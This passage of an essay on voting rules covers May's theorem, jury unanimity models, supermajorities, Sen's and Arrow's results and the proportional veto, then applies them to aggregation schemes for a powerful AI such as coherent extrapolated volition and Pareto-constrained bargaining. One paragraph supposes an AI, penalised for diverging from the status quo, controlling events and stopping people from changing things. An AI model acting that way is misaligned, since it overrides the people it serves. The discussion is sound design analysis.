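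If a voting rule treats voters alike, only the number of votes on each side can matter. When the numbers are equal, swapping the names of the options leaves the count unchanged, so a neutral rule has to declare a tie. One more vote must then break the tie, and any further votes on the same side must leave the winner in place, so the rule is majority rule.

A two-thirds threshold for change breaks neutrality, because the existing arrangement needs only a little over a third of the votes to survive. A group could restore neutrality by requiring two-thirds for either option and calling everything in between a tie, but then one more vote for either option would often fail to break the tie, and the group would need another way to decide. American criminal juries work almost exactly this way. In 49 states, a jury in a serious case must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit. Povilonis (2026)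 calls this rule "symmetrical unanimity" in *Nonunanimous Aquittals*. If the jurors disagree, the judge declares a mistrial and the prosecutor may try again. Only Oregon accepts an acquittal by ten of 12 jurors.

May's theorem assumes neutrality but doesn't show that a group should be neutral. Someone who thinks a mistaken conviction is ten times as bad as a mistaken acquittal has a reason to treat the two verdicts differently, and will reject neutrality.

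In 1969, Rae asked which rule a person should want if they did not know what future proposals would be about. He assumed that each member is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. A member loses when a proposal passes against their wishes or fails despite their support. Rae conjectured that majority rule gives a member the smallest chance of losing, and Michael Taylor proved it the same year. For a group of five, the chances are as follows:

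| Votes needed | Member loses because a proposal passes | Member loses because a proposal fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

The total counts both ways of losing as equally bad, and the result depends on that assumption. If losing by action is instead w times as bad as losing by inaction, the best rule still requires three votes when w is below 1.5, but four when w is between 1.5 and 4, and unanimity when w is above 4. In a group of any size, a proposal should pass when the share of yes votes is above w/(w + 1). In the earlier example of 100 people, each objection counted double, so w = 2 and the threshold is two-thirds.

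The formula is still L/(L + B), but it now gives a share of the votes instead of a probability. When L is nine times B, 101 people need 91 votes, whereas 54 were enough before. The earlier threshold was lower because the voters shared a goal and each vote was evidence about how to reach it, so the evidence accumulated quickly. In Rae's case the voters want different things and each no vote represents a person who will suffer the loss, so adding voters means more people to compensate or overrule but doesn't make anyone more certain of the right choice.

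Large supermajorities are best justified where a decision takes something from the people who lose the vote, such as their land or their freedom of worship. Buchanan and Tullock would also count the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which increase with the threshold. But a defender of the supermajority still has to show that losing something because of a change is worse than losing it because a change was blocked. If the law lets landlords evict tenants without notice, a tenant loses when reform fails, and it is hard to see why that loss should count for only a ninth as much as the landlord's loss from reform, as a 90 percent threshold implies.

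### Juries and strategic votes

So far we have assumed that voters say what they think, but a unanimity rule gives them a reason not to. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) uses a model of a jury to show that requiring a unanimous vote to convict can produce more convictions of innocent people than a lower threshold would.

In the model, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror receives a private signal of guilt or innocence, which is correct with a fixed probability. The jurors vote once, without talking, and the defendant is acquitted unless all of them vote to convict. All of them want to convict only if the probability of guilt is above a certain threshold.

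Suppose 12 jurors each get a signal that is right 80% of the time, and each wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 0.9. A juror whose signal points to innocence knows that her vote changes the verdict only if the other 11 vote to convict. If they vote honestly, there are 11 signals of guilt against her one of innocence, and the odds of guilt are about a million to one, so she should vote to convict. But if everyone with her signal reasons like this, votes to convict carry no information about guilt. In equilibrium, jurors with a signal of innocence fall between these extremes and vote to convict 58% of the time.

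| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12, honest votes | practically none | 93% |
| 12 of 12, strategic votes | 0.7% | 65% |
| 7 of 12, strategic votes | 0.4% | 2% |

When conviction takes seven of 12 votes, a juror's vote matters only if six others would convict and five would acquit. Her own signal is then decisive, so she has no reason to vote against it. Requiring unanimity leads to more convictions of innocent defendants and more acquittals of guilty ones than requiring seven votes. As the jury grows, the share of innocent defendants convicted under unanimity rises towards 0.8%, whereas both error rates fall towards zero if conviction requires a fixed share of votes, such as seven-twelfths.

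People do vote this way to some extent. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this in a laboratory with groups of three or six. The experimenters chose at random between two jars, one with seven red balls and three blue, the other with the colours reversed. Each subject saw one ball from the chosen jar, and the group then voted on which jar it was. One jar stood for guilt. Some groups needed a majority to choose it and others needed unanimity, and some held a straw poll before the binding vote. Subjects earned the same amount for either correct answer, so the two errors cost them the same.

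Under unanimity without a straw poll, 36% of subjects who had seen evidence of innocence voted to convict in groups of three, and 48% did in groups of six. The model, which assumes perfectly calculating players, predicts 31% and 65%. Subjects therefore voted strategically, but group size affected their votes less than the model predicts.

That shortfall greatly affects the verdicts. For groups of six, the model predicts that unanimity will convict the innocent 19% of the time and a majority of four only 7%. In the experiment, however, unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule. If 48% of those with innocent signals vote to convict instead of 65%, and everyone else behaves as predicted, the chance that all six convict an innocent defendant drops from 19% to about 7%. A few careless votes to convict do more damage under majority rule, because four are enough. So the experiment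 supports the theory of how individuals vote but undermines its most striking conclusion, that unanimity convicts more innocent defendants. On the same figures, though, unanimity would acquit nearly two-thirds of the guilty.

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, objected that the model leaves out mistrials and discussion, which are features of real trials. He added each in turn and found that honest voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, meaning that no juror gains by voting dishonestly if the others vote honestly. Unanimity then avoids wrong verdicts better than any other rule.

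In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a jury that cannot agree acquits by default, whereas in most American courts the default is another trial. The possibility of a mistrial changes a juror's reasoning because her vote can matter in two situations. If the other 11 want to convict, her vote to acquit hangs the jury. If the other 11 want to acquit, her vote to convict also hangs it, blocking an acquittal that the evidence strongly supports. The second possibility makes it risky to vote against her own reading of the evidence.

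If jurors voted without talking, the low error rate would come with many retrials. With the 80% signals used above and honest votes, only about 7% of trials would end in a verdict, and the average case would need nearly 15 trials. Juries must therefore depend heavily on discussion to reach verdicts. Jurors who share the same standard of proof can pool their signals, agree on what the evidence shows and then vote together, so the formal threshold hardly matters.

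However, the voting rule may affect how freely jurors talk. A juror who expects one stubborn colleague to seize on any doubt has a reason to keep her own doubts to herself. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen described his later work on this problem and said that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought." The models and the experiment don't establish whether unanimity is better or worse in general, but they do undermine the common assumption that a higher threshold for conviction always protects the innocent.

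Outside the courtroom, someone usually writes the proposal with the voting rule in mind. Bond and Eraslan (2007), in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, point out that earlier arguments against unanimity treated the proposal as fixed. An employer who needs the votes of 51 workers out of 100 can write a pay offer that satisfies just those 51, but one who needs all 100 votes has to offer something that the most reluctant worker will accept. Unanimity may therefore get the workers a better offer, even if it makes poor use of their information.

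A group can also separate doubts about a proposal from objections to being harmed by it. Llorente-Saguer, Bouton and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue for majority voting in which each member may vote yes, vote no or cast a veto. A member who only suspects that the proposal is a mistake votes no, and that vote is counted with the others. A member whom the proposal would hurt can veto it. Under ordinary unanimity, any no vote blocks the proposal, so members who doubt it hesitate to say so for fear of blocking a good one. The scheme depends on members saving the veto for real harm, and they have less reason to do that if threatening to use it wins them concessions.

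### Supermajorities that stop cycles

Even voters with perfect information, whose losses all count equally, have one reason to want more than a simple majority. Suppose three councillors are choosing between a park, a library and a road. The first ranks them park, library, road; the second ranks them library, road, park; and the third ranks them road, park, library. Two councillors prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the road, and two prefer the road to the park. Whatever the council builds, a majority would rather have something else, and whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result.

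A higher threshold would stop this particular cycle, but only unanimity rules out cycles whatever people's preferences are. Suppose 100 options are arranged in a circle, and each of 100 voters ranks them clockwise from a different starting point. For each option, 99 of the 100 voters prefer it to the next one, so the group could go all the way round the circle with a 99% majority for each change.

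Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a 64% majority is enough if voters are sufficiently alike. They set two conditions. In the simplest version of the first, policies can be placed on a map, and each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their favourite point. The second is that the density of these favourite points is concave, which roughly means that people cluster around a single centre and thin out steadily, with no separate camps.

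Suppose the current policy is the average of everyone's favourite policies and someone proposes another. A straight line halfway between the two separates the voters closer to one from those closer to the other. With two policy dimensions and under the second condition, any line through the average leaves at least 27/64 of the voters, or 42%, on each side, so no rival policy can win more than 58%. The limit is 56% with one dimension and 59% with three, and it keeps rising as dimensions are added but never passes 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%. If change requires 64% of the vote, no rival can therefore beat the average policy, however many issues are involved. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) later proved in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the average voter's favourite policy is unbeatable at 64% under considerably weaker conditions.

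Polarised societies fail the second condition. If three equal camps sit at the corners of a triangle and the current policy is in the middle, a small move towards any two camps wins two-thirds of the votes, which is enough to pass under the 64% rule. The theorem is therefore least useful in deeply divided societies, where people drafting a constitution might most want to rely on it.

This argument for a supermajority is separate from the fear of bad changes. The rule gives the group somewhere to stop, but not necessarily somewhere better than the alternatives. Many policies may be unbeatable when change requires a 64% majority, including some far from the average, and a group that starts at one of those will stay there.

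### Asking what the status quo has going for it

Each of these arguments gives a possible reason for making change hard. But people also defend existing arrangements out of habit, which they can mistake for prudence. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggested a way to tell the difference. Their main example is a safe and affordable technique for raising human intelligence. The test is to ask anyone who thinks raising it would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If they say that lowering it would be bad too, they must believe that present intelligence is at or near the best possible level, and they should be able to explain why it is.

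Intelligence could take many values, and very few of them can be better than all nearby values, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the current value were one of those few. *Reversal test*, an Alignment Forum page, gives the example of human lifespan. People who think a longer lifespan would be undesirable should either welcome a shorter one or have strong reasons for thinking the present one is just right.

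Bostrom and Ord accept that such reasons often exist. Evolution may have tuned a trait to its surroundings. The disadvantages of moving to a new value may outweigh its benefits, or the move may carry risks that nobody can estimate well. The last two are the error costs and the irreversibility described above, and anyone who appeals to them should be able to say roughly how large they are.

Bostrom and Ord added a second test that sets aside the burdens of making a change. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors can offset the damage with a permanent treatment that raises it. Most people would want the treatment. Then the chemical disappears, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone acts to lower it. Few people would want to poison the water again to restore the old level. If so, they did not object to the higher level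 itself, and their resistance to the original proposal must have come from the burdens or risks of the change, or from habit.

We can apply the same test to decision rules. Suppose a town needs two-thirds of its council to raise or lower a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. This rule favours 50 over every other limit. A councillor might defend it by saying that drivers have learned the limit and new signs cost money. Those are reasons to avoid frequent changes, but they are much weaker reasons against one change that would last for decades. If the councillor has no other reason, the threshold is probably too high. We can also ask a councillor who refuses to lower the threshold to 60% whether raising it to 75% would be an improvement.

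The test works best on things that come in degrees. It is harder to apply to whether a country should have a monarchy, because there may be no opposite change to consider. People may also value an old building or a language because it exists and they have lived with it, even if they do not think it is the best possible. That attachment is a reason to protect the building or language, but a much weaker reason for a rule that protects every existing arrangement, including those valued only by the people who profit from them.

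## What unanimity and Pareto rules allow and forbid

Two different demands are named after Vilfredo Pareto. Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers x to y, the group should rank x above y. This demand is weak because it applies only when people already agree. Majority rule satisfies it, and so does dictatorship, since a dictator who shares everyone's preference for x will choose x. A Pareto constraint allows the group to act only if nobody ends up worse off than at the baseline. This is a much stronger demand, because anyone who would lose from an action can forbid it.

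Suppose 99 people would gain from a new railway and one would lose. The Pareto principle doesn't apply to this choice, but a Pareto constraint forbids building the railway unless the 99 compensate the loser. People can easily go from accepting the principle to accepting the constraint without noticing that the constraint gives everyone a veto. Some rules also create vetoes that their designers never intended.

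### Ties that work like vetoes

Around 1970 the economist Amartya Sen described a rule based only on unanimous agreement. A group ranks x above y if at least one member prefers x and no member prefers y. If neither option ranks above the other, the group treats them as tied. Sen called this the Pareto-extension rule because it extends the rankings everyone agrees on into a complete ranking.

Suppose Ann and Ben must choose between a large swimming pool, a small pool and a theatre, all at the same price. Ann ranks them large pool, small pool, theatre. Ben ranks them theatre, large pool, small pool. Both prefer the large pool to the small one, so Sen's rule ranks it higher. They disagree about whether the theatre is better than either pool, so the rule ties it with both. These ties mean only that Ann and Ben have no agreed ranking. If the theatre were exactly as good as each pool, the two pools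 would have to be equally good, but the rule ranks the large one higher.

Under Sen's rule, any member can turn a ranking into a tie. If 99 people prefer the theatre and one prefers the large pool, the two options tie, because each side can block the other's choice from ranking higher. The rule itself has no status-quo bias, but the way the group handles ties can add one. If a tie means keeping what exists, the group will leave the status quo only for a Pareto improvement, and Sen's rule becomes a Pareto constraint. If the group instead drew lots among the tied options, the same vetoes would not favour the status quo.

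Without a tie-break, Sen's rule permits many outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a cake and each wants as much of it as possible. If they divide the whole cake, giving one of them more means giving the other less, so all such divisions tie, including the one in which Ann gets everything. The rule would stop them from throwing half the cake away, but it ranks a fair division no higher than an unfair one.

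### Why consistent rankings need vetoes

One might hope for a rule that settles more questions and gives nobody a veto. The oligarchy theorem shows that no such rule exists under four conditions:

- The rule must work for any combination of rankings that members might have.
- It must satisfy the Pareto principle.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.
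- The group's strict preferences must be transitive, so that if it ranks x above y and y above z, it also ranks x above z.

With at least three options and a finite number of members, some members then form an oligarchy. If all the oligarchs prefer x to y, the group ranks x above y whatever the others want. Each oligarch also has a veto, so if one prefers x to y, the group cannot rank y above x. Allan Gibbard proved this in 1969 in a paper that remained unpublished for decades, and Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein published a proof in 1972.

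A coalition is decisive if it can get any option ranked above any other when all its members agree, even if everyone else objects. The proof depends on the fact that the overlap of two decisive coalitions is also decisive. Suppose coalitions G and H are both decisive. Everyone in G prefers x to y, everyone in H prefers y to z, and only the people in both prefer x to z. The group ranks x above y because of G and y above z because of H, so by transitivity it ranks x above z, which only the people in the overlap wanted. By independence, they could get the same result whatever anyone thought of y, and a similar argument extends their power to every other pair of options.

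By the Pareto principle, the whole group is decisive. The overlap of any two decisive coalitions is also decisive, so repeatedly taking overlaps leads to a smallest decisive coalition, called the oligarchy. Suppose Carol belongs to the oligarchy and prefers x to y, but the group still ranks y above x. The people whose preferences produced that ranking would then form a decisive coalition without Carol. Its overlap with the oligarchy would be a decisive coalition smaller than the smallest one, which is impossible, so Carol must have a veto.

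Suppose any four members of a five-member council can decide. Members 1 to 4 are decisive, and so are members 2 to 5, so a transitive ranking would require members 2, 3 and 4 to be decisive on their own. But no member belongs to every group of four, so the council cannot keep a threshold of four and also guarantee a transitive ranking. If it wants transitivity and equal treatment, the oligarchy has to include all five members, which is in effect Sen's rule.

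Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem of 1951 requires ties to be transitive too. If the theatre ties with both pools, the pools must tie with each other. Under this stricter requirement, the oligarchy is one person, a dictator. Relaxing it allows a larger oligarchy, possibly including everyone, but every member has a veto. In 1984 John Weymark showed that a similar result holds if a group keeps full transitivity but may leave some pairs of options unranked. There is still an oligarchy, and when its members disagree about two options, the group does not rank them.

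A group could require even less, only that its preferences never form a circle. Suppose there is a circle of m options in which the group prefers each to the next. Each voter must oppose at least one of these preferences, because no voter's own ranking is circular. If the threshold is k votes out of n, at most n − k voters can oppose each preference, so a circle is possible only if m(n − k) is at least n. With 100 voters, three options and a threshold of 67, m(n − k) is 3 × 33 = 99, which is less than 100, so there can be no circle, and nobody has a veto. With ten options, the threshold has to rise to 91 to rule out a circle, and with 100 options, as in the earlier example, only unanimity is enough.

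| What the group demands of its ranking | Who has a veto |
|---|---|
| Preferences and ties are both transitive | A single dictator |
| Preferences are transitive but ties need not be | Every member of an oligarchy, which may be everyone |
| Preferences never form a circle, and votes are equal | Possibly nobody if there are few options, but everyone once there are as many options as voters |

A powerful AI would have far more options than there are people, so requiring only that collective preferences contain no cycles would not help it much. But these theorems all concern rules that use only people's rankings. Coherent extrapolated volition also weighs how strongly people feel, so the theorems don't apply to it, and it can override a mild objection without producing inconsistent choices.

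Somebody then has to measure everyone's feelings on a common scale. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg examines a natural-looking method in which an AI scores every option for every person, rescales each person's scores to have the same variance (a measure of spread), and picks the option with the highest total. He points out that someone who values only one option and finds all the others equally worthless would gain complete control.

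Suppose there are 12 million options and an ordinary person's scores are spread evenly from worst to best. After rescaling, that person's best and worst scores are about 3.5 apart. The obsessive gives every option the same score except one favourite, and rescaling widens that single gap to about 3,500. The obsessive can therefore outvote nearly 1,000 ordinary people who rank the favourite last, and with 10²¹ options could outvote all of humanity.

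### Bargaining in the shadow of a lottery

Bargaining lets strength of feeling count without anyone having to measure it, because people give up what they care about less to get what they care about more. Bostrom proposed a parliament that bargains in this way for a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right, and the delegates negotiate over what the person should do.

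Delegates with a secure majority would have no reason to negotiate. Cederborg imagines that 51% of humanity agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant if an AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. This majority would get its way under any rule that always picks an option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote, when one exists. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little would not risk a civil war to get its way, but with a powerful AI on its side it would face no such risk.

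Bostrom's delegates therefore negotiate believing that a lottery will settle the matter, with each vote equally likely to be drawn. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum post that set out to develop the idea, describes this as a "fake randomization step", since no lottery takes place. A delegation with 10% of the votes believes it has a 10% chance of dictating the result, so the others have to offer it something. The cruel majority would believe it had a 49% chance of losing everything, and would quickly drop its plan.

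This makes the baseline for bargaining a world in which a randomly chosen person is dictator. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg took Arbital's account of coherent extrapolated volition to rely on such a parliament, with people in place of moral theories, and argued that people would gain bargaining power by wanting to hurt others. Suppose a man called Bill sincerely believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. The others will make concessions to stop him from voting for that, and the worse the treatment he has in mind, the more they will concede.

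Yudkowsky accepted this objection in a 2023 note on Arbital, which includes a calculation. Suppose 1% of people would genuinely like to create Hell for everyone but themselves, the other 99% would all choose Heaven, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0 and Hell is worth −100, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of the 99%. They would do slightly better to get nothing and let the 1% have the whole future.

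If Hell were only ten times as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery would be worth 0.89, and the 1% could extract at most about a ninth of what the others would have had. If Hell were a million times as bad, one person in a million could take everything. The result therefore depends on how much more an AI could worsen a life than improve it. Yudkowsky's objection applies if most people consider the worst outcome much worse than the best outcome is good.

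The forum post mentions a plan to forbid delegates from blackmailing each other, though nobody had fully specified the ban. It would not help here, because Yudkowsky's 1% want Hell for its own sake and would vote for it even if nobody offered them anything to stop. He wrote that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to build such an AI.

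The lottery is much safer in the setting Bostrom designed it for, where one person is torn between moral theories such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. It would be surprising if either theory required torturing the other's supporters, whereas among billions of people, some are certain to demand that others be tortured.

### An AI that may leave nobody worse off

An obvious fix is to keep the lottery but let the delegates choose only among Pareto improvements, so that nobody can vote for Hell. The idea goes back to the researcher David Dalrymple ("davidad"). In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), he argued that plans for ending the danger from unsafe superintelligence should be "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". He also gave a practical reason, which was that engineers and governments could work together more easily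 if they did not have to hide their goals. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* repeats Dalrymple's aim and lists four research agendas that address it.

Dalrymple wanted to find such plans by Nash bargaining, which picks the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains over the baseline. Suppose two towns share a budget, and each values the outcome at 100 if it dictates the spending and 0 if the other does. If the baseline is an even lottery over which town dictates, each expects 50. A plan worth 80 to both gives gains of 30 and 30, with a product of 900. A plan worth 95 to one and 55 to the other gives gains of 45 and 5, with a product of 225, so the towns choose the even plan.

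When Cederborg pointed out what a fanatic could do if chosen as the random dictator, Dalrymple explained that he had not meant the dictator to decide everything, only to choose among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. The dictator could not have heretics tortured, because that would leave the heretics worse off than if the AI had never existed.

Cederborg replied that this repair fails for a different reason. In a large enough population, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for someone by that person's own preferences. None of the AI's options is then a Pareto improvement, so the delegates have nothing to vote on.

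Two people are enough to make the argument. Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no AI than let one that neglects this duty decide the world's fate. Dave is a heretic by Bob's standards and does not want to be punished.

| | For Bob | For Dave |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that punishes Dave | Better than no AI | Worse than no AI |
| An AI that leaves Dave alone | Worse than no AI | Better than no AI |

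Sen's rule would rank these two AIs and "no AI" as tied, since moving from any one of them to another makes either Bob or Dave worse off. The Pareto principle therefore excludes none of the three. The Pareto constraint excludes both AIs, but only because "no AI" is the baseline.

Views like Bob's can block everything even if they are extremely rare. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of holding them, the chance that at least one of eight billion people did would be 99.97%. A smarter AI could not avoid the problem by considering more actions, because every action either punishes Dave or does not.

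### What it costs to buy off a fanatic

A commenter who debated this with Cederborg offered a counterexample. Nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake. One button can produce 20 more cakes, and another produces torture. Each heretic counts the cakes he receives, minus any torture. The fanatic counts his own cakes, plus the heretics' torture, minus the cakes they receive. If the fanatic gets 11 of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, every heretic gains one, and the fanatic gains 11 and loses nine, for a net gain of two. Everyone is better off without anyone pressing the torture button.

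The commenter admitted that this was not especially fair, since a tenth of the group gets more than half the cakes. The split becomes much less fair with more fanatics, because each of them needs separate compensation for the same heretics' cakes. The Pareto constraint stops fanatics from hurting people, but it still lets them demand compensation for other people's gains. If there are F fanatics, each must get more cakes than all the heretics combined, which leaves the heretics with less than 1/(F + 1) of the total. If three of the ten people were fanatics, the seven heretics would share fewer than five of the 20 cakes. On the same assumptions, a million fanatics would leave the rest of humanity with less than a millionth of the gains.

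More generally, the commenter argued that Pareto improvements exist as long as the gains from a deal outweigh people's desire to make each other worse off. This seems likely in much of ordinary life, where fanatics and heretics already trade with each other.

But the condition can fail even if everyone has a price. Cederborg describes two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, whose religions define heresy so differently that everyone, including each of them, is a heretic to at least one of the two. Suppose each man dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself. Gregg benefits only if he gets more cakes than Jeff, and Jeff only if he gets more than Gregg, so even a trillion cakes could not make both better off. If each minded the other's cakes only half as much as he valued his own, they could split the cakes evenly and both gain.

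So much depends on how spiteful people are. The commenter cited survey results in which more than 20% of people said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two. On the cake scale, these people mind the other person's well-being at least half as much as they value their own. But they didn't have to take the punch to answer the survey, and fewer might go through with it.

Bob is a harder case than Gregg or Jeff because he objects to the kind of agent that is in charge, so no amount of cake would win his agreement.

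### Whether Bob would change his mind

The delegates would represent people's extrapolated volitions, and the commenter doubted that Bob's objection would survive extrapolation. Heretics already go unpunished, so an AI that left them alone would not add to the injustice. Bob would not mind a lenient AI if there were no heretics, which suggests he does not object to such an AI in itself. The idea of heresy might also stop making sense to people who knew the truth about the universe. Much moral disagreement comes from differences in knowledge and experience, which extrapolation would reduce.

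Cederborg answered that Bob is comparing two worlds where heretics go unpunished, only one of which has an unethical AI in charge. He thought this kind of judgement would be unusually stable. Bob classes a lenient AI as unethical without weighing its other actions, just as a murderer remains a murderer whatever good he does later. If Bob didn't reach that view by calculation, correcting his factual mistakes need not change it.

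The commenter still thought it only about 20% likely that objections like Bob's ruled out every Pareto improvement, and gave rough odds for three ways in which they might not:

- There was a 20% chance that the objections would not survive extrapolation.
- There was a 50% chance that some improvement would respect them. For example, the delegates might create an AI that was unable to punish Dave and so had no duty to do it.
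- There was an 80% chance that delegates who knew everything and had reflected for an eternity would find a solution nobody has thought of.

If these were independent, the chance that all three failed would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%, well below the commenter's own 20%. But the commenter had warned that the figures were neither stable nor precise.

Cederborg rejected the last two. Bob regards deliberately creating an AI that cannot punish Dave as another way of letting Dave go unpunished. Brilliant delegates could not invent a way out either, because they would vote on a list of permitted actions that they had no power to extend. If they could extend it, the fanatics' delegates could put punishment back on the list.

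Cederborg seems to have the stronger argument here, because a Pareto constraint depends on the most stubborn person in the world, however much everyone else softens. Extrapolation would have to change everyone like Bob. Designers could choose a method of extrapolation that was sure to do so, but they would then be rewriting people's values to get the answer they wanted, and a veto would give its holder little power if designers could first change what its holder wanted.

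### What to compare the AI with

The commenter eventually agreed that Bob's argument was correct for Dalrymple's baseline, a world with no superintelligence. Compared with that world, Bob is already worse off once the AI is running, even if it bakes a single cake or does nothing. The constraint then forbids inaction as well as action, so the AI has no permitted default.

The commenter suggested comparing each proposal with what would happen if the AI were built but did nothing. Bob could no longer object to the AI's existence, since it would exist either way. Doing nothing would always be allowed, because it is the baseline and so can't leave anyone worse off than the baseline. People would also have to consider that whoever had built the idle AI would probably try something else.

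Cederborg replied with a second man, Bob2, who shares Bob's moral views but thinks that something that never acts is not an agent. Bob2 does not object to an idle AI, but he objects as soon as it does anything while leaving heretics unpunished. Dave still objects if it punishes him, so the AI stays idle. The commenter found Bob2 much less convincing than Bob. Even if Bob2 exists, the new baseline is a clear improvement, because a machine that does nothing is safer than one whose rules forbid everything, including doing nothing.

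In a more extreme thought experiment, Cederborg made the baseline a world in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they are on fire for as long as it can. Gregg and Jeff, if they are rigid enough, would block every rescue even from this world, because any improvement in anyone's life helps someone whom one of them considers a heretic. Nobody would choose this baseline on purpose, but it shows that a Pareto constraint does not protect people from a terrible baseline.

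Penalising an AI for changing the status quo can still lead it to interfere with people. Elsewhere in his list, Dalrymple defines the status quo as the course events would take if no powerful AI acted, and proposes penalising an AI's plans according to how far they make events diverge from it. He notes that this would give the AI a reason to control unrelated events so that they matched its predictions, and it might then stop people from changing things for themselves. He suggests making the AI treat human decisions as deeply uncertain, so that its best way to limit divergence is to leave people alone.

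### Leaving out preferences about other people

The Pareto constraint fails because people have preferences about each other, so one possible fix is to tell the AI to ignore some of those preferences. One commenter suggested that nobody should be able to reject an action because it makes Dave happier, though they could reject it if Dave's knuckle-cracking annoyed them. Cederborg thought this would not be enough, because one person may reject any future in which a certain kind of agent is in charge while another rejects any future in which it is not, even if neither wishes anyone harm.

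*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes giving each person influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. In one version, the AI would count a preference about a person, Steve, only if the preference expressed concern for his well-being or he approved of counting it. Steve could then veto any other preference about him, but he would have no general veto over what the AI did.

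An example Sen published in 1970 shows that rules of this kind can conflict even with the weak Pareto principle. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and the options are that a prude reads it, a libertine reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the libertine to it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

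If each man decides about his own reading, the prude leaves the book alone and the libertine reads it, though both would have preferred the prude to read it instead. They agree on this only because each has a preference about what the other reads, and Cederborg's rule would ignore those preferences unless the other man approved. The AI would therefore let the libertine read the book, against the wishes of both men. That may be reasonable if it protects Dave from Bob, but it means giving up the principle of respecting unanimous preferences, which seemed almost too weak to question.

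It is also often unclear whom a preference is about. Bob might insist that his complaint concerns the AI's conduct, not Dave personally. Cederborg accepts that there would be many borderline cases and regards this kind of influence as necessary but not sufficient for a safe AI.

### Rationing the veto

Groups can also keep vetoes but limit how many options each person can block. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto, under which a coalition can block a share of the options slightly smaller than its share of the voters. With m options and n voters, a coalition of |T| members can block ⌈m|T|/n⌉ − 1 options, where the brackets round up to a whole number. With 20 options and 100 voters, a coalition of 30 can block ⌈6⌉ − 1 = 5 options.

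| Size of coalition, out of 100 voters | Options it can block, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 |
| 49 | 9 |
| 51 | 10 |
| 70 | 13 |
| 100 | 19 |

Rounding up and then subtracting one always gives less than the coalition's exact share. So however the 100 voters divide into separate coalitions, those coalitions can never block all 20 options between them. If 70 people block 13 options and the other 30 block five, two are left.

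An option fails Moulin's test if all the members of some coalition prefer certain other options to it and can together block everything else. For example, suppose the same 30 people all prefer 15 particular options to a proposed tax. They can block the remaining five options, including the tax, so the tax fails. Moulin proved that at least one option always passes. A Pareto constraint doesn't guarantee this, as the case of Bob and Dave shows.

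The proportional veto treats the status quo as one of the 20 options, with no special treatment, so six people who all rank it last can block it. Under a unanimity rule, the same six could stop any change but could not force one. The proportional veto therefore protects minorities from existing arrangements as well as new ones, and it gives no extra blocking power to people who are content with the status quo.

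A proportional veto also removes the advantage that choosing a dictator at random gives to cruel people. Suppose an AI must choose among 1,000 options for 1,000 people, ten of whom are Yudkowsky's 1%. The ten can block nine options, and the other 990 can block 989. The 990 can block Hell if they can agree on 11 options that they all prefer to it. The ten have no chance of becoming dictator, so nobody has to make concessions to get them to give up their plans. Bob could not paralyse the AI either, because one person can block nothing unless there are more options than voters.

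Dave is no stronger than Bob, however. If the AI's plans threaten only Dave, he can block at most a tiny share of them and has to hope that enough other people care what happens to him. The proportional veto protects sizeable minorities far better than isolated individuals, who would still need other kinds of rights.

The protection also depends on who draws up the list of options. In the earlier example, 51% of people would mildly enjoy persecuting the other 49%. If eight of the 20 options involve persecution, the 49% can block them all and have one block left over. But if somebody rewrites the list so that 15 of the 20 options are slightly different versions of the same persecution, the 49% can block only nine of those, while the majority can block all five harmless options. An AI could count near-identical options as one, but somebody would then have to choose how to group futures, as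 with Yudkowsky's rule about narrow slices.

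## Unanimity in the economics of Wicksell, Buchanan and Tullock

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed a way for parliaments to divide taxes so that public spending would nearly satisfy a Pareto constraint. Those who gained most from a public project would pay most of its cost, so nearly everyone could vote for it.

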